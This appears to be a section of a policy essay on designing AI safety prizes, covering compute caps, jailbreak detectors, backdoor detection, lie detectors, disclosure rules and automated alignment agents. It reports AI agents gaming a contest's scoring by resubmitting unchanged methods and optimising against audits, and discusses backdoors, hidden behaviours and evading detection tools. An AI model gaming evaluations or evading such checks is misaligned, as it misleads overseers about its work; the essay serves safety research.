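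A compute cap keeps scoring affordable and lets outsiders compete on the same machine, as in ARC Prize. It is also useful for safeguards because a program that screens requests to a chatbot must run on every one. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares programs for spotting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One based on a language model with 2 billion parameters cost $13.54 per million requests, and the cheapest cost $0.17. On attacks like those in the training data, their F1 scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms, were 0.974 and about 0.96. A contest judged only on accuracy would rank the first program higher, although it costs about 80 times as much.

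Another method that takes little compute is the linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model takes about 54 billion, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. A compute cap encourages entrants to look for methods like this.

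The argument for a tight compute cap is weaker for work done once per model. A company that audits a model before release can run the audit for days, and such a cap would rule out thorough methods for little practical benefit.

Real attackers also don't have to follow the organiser's compute cap. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier research in which jailbreaks succeeded more often as attackers made more attempts, roughly following a power law. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of beating a safeguard, and attempts are independent. An organiser who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of beating it at least once, while an attacker who makes 100,000 is almost certain to. An organiser should therefore cap the safeguard's compute but give the people attacking it a far larger compute budget.

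### Do safety methods work on larger models?

A cap also limits the size of the models that entrants can study. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the AI company Martian, argues that small models are good enough for much safety research. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger) in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They found an adjustment to the model's activations that suppressed the behaviour. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred similar adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

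Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that such methods generalise to frontier-scale systems, but that claim goes well beyond what these two experiments show. Kimi K3 is 350 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model.

Some training methods have worked on somewhat larger models. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that one method raised average safety scores from 80% to 99% on a 14-billion-parameter model and from 74% to nearly 100% on a 32-billion-parameter one, with little effect on reasoning. But the smaller model refused 6.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

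*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no steady relationship between model size and safety, and larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most open-weight families. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety scores rose almost in line with size up to about 4 billion parameters, which suggests that smaller models may be too limited to learn complex safety behaviour. A contest on very small models could therefore reward a fix for a problem that larger models don't have.

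Canale asks how much work it takes to bring models of different sizes up to the same safety standard. If N is the model's size, the effort is

B = a × N^α

where a is a constant and α differs from one problem to another. If α is 0.5, a model ten times as large needs about three times the effort. If α is more than 1, the effort grows faster than the model does.

In tests on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. The estimate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether effort grows more slowly than model size. The preprint has a single author and mostly covers one family of models, so the exact values matter less than how much they differ between problems.

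Canale also shows why small models can give false reassurance. Suppose the total effort is 10 × N^0.5 + 0.1 × N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raises the effort from 10.1 to 34.8, which looks like an α of about 0.54. Extending that trend to a trillion parameters predicts an effort of about 410, but the formula gives about 3,480 because the second term, which adds little in small models, dominates in large ones.

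A safety prize can reasonably select finalists by testing methods on small models. If a method is meant for large models, its final score should come from tests on large ones.

### Open release

Capability prizes require publication so that other researchers can build on the result. The reason to require it is stronger for safety prizes, because a safeguard that one company keeps secret doesn't protect the users of its competitors' models. Publication also lets other people check whether a method works. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

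*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes a similar case from the history of computer security, where outside researchers with access to a product have helped make it safer. It recommends clear procedures for reporting flaws in AI systems.

The usual objection to open-release rules in safety prizes concerns information hazards, true information that could cause harm if it spread. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publication helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. They warned against simply applying the customs of software security to AI. A software company can often fix a reported flaw with a small update, but an AI developer who learns of a new jailbreak may have to retrain the model, and cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

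*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers what happens when a safety result also makes models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reduce accidents but also make the model more useful to someone with bad intentions.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share those details only with vetted people, or announce a result now and release the materials later. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar arrangement, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get detailed scenarios. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends a similar approach and adds, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that some research is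 too hazardous to do at all.

A prize could also require entrants to publish their method but let them withhold some of what they found with it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a model's hidden behaviours, without knowing what triggers them, by training it briefly on a small, fixed set of examples. The researchers tested the method in controlled settings, so publishing it does not reveal a weakness in anyone's product. If a contestant used it on a commercial model and found something dangerous, the rules could require them to tell the developer before publishing the finding.

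An organiser who allows exceptions must prevent entrants from calling their code dangerous just to keep it secret. Under Navaie's procedure, a committee with outside members would write down who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, what would reduce the risk, how much to release and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public record, and others could appeal. In a prize, the payment should be the same whether or not the committee restricts publication, because otherwise entrants would lose money by admitting that their work was hazardous.

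### Access to a model's internals

The credits in the AI Cyber Challenge paid for calls to closed models but could not buy access to the models' activations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often see only a model's answers, while a company's own staff may see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

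*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example from the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven agreed questions, but they could not query the main model involved.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how far extra data can replace internal access. They trained lie detectors for four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and scored them on the measure that Aletheia's Quest eventually used, where 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and the activations from one layer. Combining the larger dataset with the activations raised the score to 0.98. Using a detector 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

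More data therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing access. Detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on kinds of lies found in the training data, but only 0.67 on new kinds. In some tests, more access or more data made detectors worse at spotting the new kinds, perhaps because they had become too specialised.

Access to a model's internals is not always the most useful help. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours for researchers to find. An AI agent searching for these behaviours did best with tools that used only the models' answers. But in an earlier exercise cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with a model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

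A laboratory could give contestants access without handing over its model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that people with access to activations could reverse-engineer a model, and suggests keeping the parameters on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on site. Upadhyay and colleagues would instead require laboratories to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, trained on the same data but with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. Outsiders could study the analog freely, but the results would still need checking on the full model.

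### Should frontier laboratories compete?

Barring laboratories from entering would exclude many of the people who know these models best. It could also make a winning method less useful. The method cannot protect most users until a laboratory adopts it, and a laboratory may adopt it sooner if its own researchers helped develop it.

The argument for barring large laboratories is that a prize might pay for work they would have done anyway. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites an Anthropic estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety, based on rough labels for a single week. Laboratories may well spend too little on safety, but a $1 million prize is unlikely to change what such large companies do. NVIDIA's team said it would have worked on mathematical reasoning without AIMO's prize, and a laboratory could easily say the same about lie detection.

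Outside work is still needed. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. A laboratory also has a conflict of interest in a contest that might expose faults in its own products.

A sponsor could let laboratories enter but not win prize money. Those that published their methods would be ranked alongside outsiders, and the money would go to the best eligible outsider. The ranking would show how outsiders' methods compare with the laboratories'.

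### When computing pays for research labour

AI agents can now do some of the research for a contest entry. They read papers, propose methods, write code, run experiments and revise the code based on the results. A team that can spend more on computing can therefore get more research done.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* introduced an early example in April 2026. AI agents had to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements, and were scored on the share of the performance gap between the two models that they closed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent seven days adjusting existing methods and scored 0.23, while nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days. The agents' combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. However, when the researchers tried one of the agents'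 best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a training method, and a separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. Agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

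The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

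Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten problems. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search. The largest model in the search had 7 billion parameters, so these larger models had at most about 33 billion.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers were paid $150.

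This contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the best agent method for each problem was picked from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In Anthropic's headline comparison on deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for people, the human figure is also an average of six proposals. The agents' best method beat the best of those proposals by only 20%.

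In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised its data against the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, so the 65% may overstate how well it did.

Chen and colleagues originally called their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is closer to the evidence. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when work is hard to judge, agents could make systematic mistakes that nobody notices. A high score on a known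 test would not rule out such mistakes.

### What agents mean for a compute cap

Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model calls, plus the cost of GPUs. An outsider might be able to afford that, but a large company could pay for 100 such runs and submit the best result. A cap on evaluation compute would not reduce this advantage, which works like the uncapped preparation in the earlier contest model.

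Agents could also help small teams catch up. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists spent more on staff than on computing, and an outsider who cannot hire ten engineers may be able to afford some agents. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) have released an agent for fixing safety failures, and Anthropic has released the software from the August study. Whether the gap between rich and poor teams grows depends on how much additional runs improve on the first, which neither of Anthropic's experiments measured.

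An organiser could restrict submissions to limit the advantage, but Wen and colleagues found that submission limits discouraged their agents from exploiting the scoring system only when they were very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. In the August study, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Scoring finalists once on fresh problems would make such resubmissions much less useful.

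Organisers can limit part of the development compute if they retrain the winning entries themselves. Draft rules in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) suggested limits of about $100 of computing and five hours of human feedback for each task, which the organisers would check by retraining the top entries. Retraining would catch a team that needed $10,000 of computing to train its final program, but not one that spent $10,000 on agents to find a method that costs $100 to train.

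Equal credits for finalists would at least give every team some agent time. At $22 an hour, $5,000 buys about 227 hours.

### Two possible rule sets

A sponsor could combine these rules differently for two safety prizes, one for finding behaviours that the organiser has planted in models and one for an interpretability tool that must work on large models. The amounts are illustrative.

| Rule | Finding planted behaviours | Interpretability tool |
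|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify a model's hidden behaviour, or report that it has none | Use a model's internals to predict which answers will be false or harmful |
| Qualifying round | Eight small models, open to anyone | One model with 7 billion parameters, open to anyone |
| Final | 20 teams and 40 open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters | Ten teams and one open-weight model with 70 billion parameters |
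| Evaluation compute | Eight GPU-hours per model | 100 GPU-hours for setup, then 1% of the model's own computing per answer |
| Help for finalists | $5,000 in credits | $50,000 in cash and free access to the large model |
| Other models allowed | One open-weight model, the same for every team | None while the tool is running |
| Open release | All code before payment | All code before payment, unless a committee restricts it |
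| Frontier laboratories | Ranked but not paid | Ranked but not paid, and invited to supply a closed model |

### A prize for finding planted behaviours

Finding a hidden behaviour can make it much easier to remove. When Canale knew a backdoor's trigger, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training that did not target the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five model sizes tested.

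In the final, 30 of the 40 models would have a planted behaviour and ten would have none. The score would be the share of planted behaviours that a program identifies, minus the share of clean models that it flags. A program that identifies 18 of the 30 and flags two clean models scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One that identifies 21 but flags five clean models scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The organiser should use several methods to plant behaviours and leave at least one out of the practice models. *AuditBench* found that behaviours taught through artificial documents were easier to detect than those taught through demonstrations. If the final used only familiar methods, a program might win by recognising how the organiser trains its models, then fail elsewhere, as Goyal's lie detectors failed on new kinds of lies.

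The eight-hour cap mainly controls the organiser's costs. Twenty teams and 40 models would need up to 6,400 GPU-hours, or about $79,000 at the $12.29 an hour Upadhyay and colleagues use in their estimate. Teams could spend the time questioning the model, examining its internals or training it briefly to bring out hidden behaviour.

Teams could also use one open-weight model to write questions, because the most effective tools in *AuditBench* relied on a second model for this. The organiser should supply this model and block any others, so that no team gains an advantage from a stronger model, as one team did in Aletheia's Quest.

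Publishing the winning code would let every developer use it, but someone could also train a model to evade it. The organiser should therefore keep some models with planted behaviours secret and use them to retest the tools later. These tests would not show whether a tool that finds planted behaviours also finds those that arise by accident in ordinary training. A separate bonus for finding a previously unknown behaviour in a real model would give teams a reason to look for accidental ones. Teams would report what they find privately to the developer before publishing it.

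### A prize for an interpretability tool

The qualifying round would keep entry cheap, but only results on the 70-billion-parameter model would decide the winner. Finalists would receive cash before the final round because adapting a tool to a much larger model takes staff time as well as computing. DARPA's semifinal awards served a similar purpose.

A tool should also have to beat a program that reads only the model's answers. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, such detectors scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another. A tool that scored 0.97 on both would close 86% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 on the first model and 67% on the second. Ranking tools by the share of the gap they close would reward the use of information from the model's internals. Banning other models during scoring would stop a tool from having a second model check the facts.

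Teams would report how much computing they used at both model sizes, so that readers could estimate how much a larger model would need. Suppose one tool takes 2 GPU-hours to set up at 7 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion, while another takes 1 and 30. If the same growth continued, the first would take 200 GPU-hours at 700 billion parameters and the second 900. The second tool uses less computing in the qualifying round but would use more than four times as much as the first on the largest model. Two measurements are not enough for a firm forecast, especially given Canale's warning about small models, but readers could use them to spot a tool whose computing needs grow quickly.

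After the final, a laboratory could test the top three tools on a closed frontier model, either at its offices or through a service that keeps the parameters on its own servers. The laboratory would receive any findings about its model 90 days before publication, to give it time to respond. The committee could extend the delay if publishing would still be dangerous, but would have to set a new publication date.

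Part of the prize could depend on whether a tool works in this last test. The organiser would need an alternative, such as a very large open-weight model, so that the laboratory couldn't prevent an outsider from being paid by withdrawing. Holding Kimi K3 in memory would take about 23 H100s by the earlier estimate, which is roughly $280 an hour at the same GPU price. Testing three tools for 100 hours each would therefore cost about $85,000.
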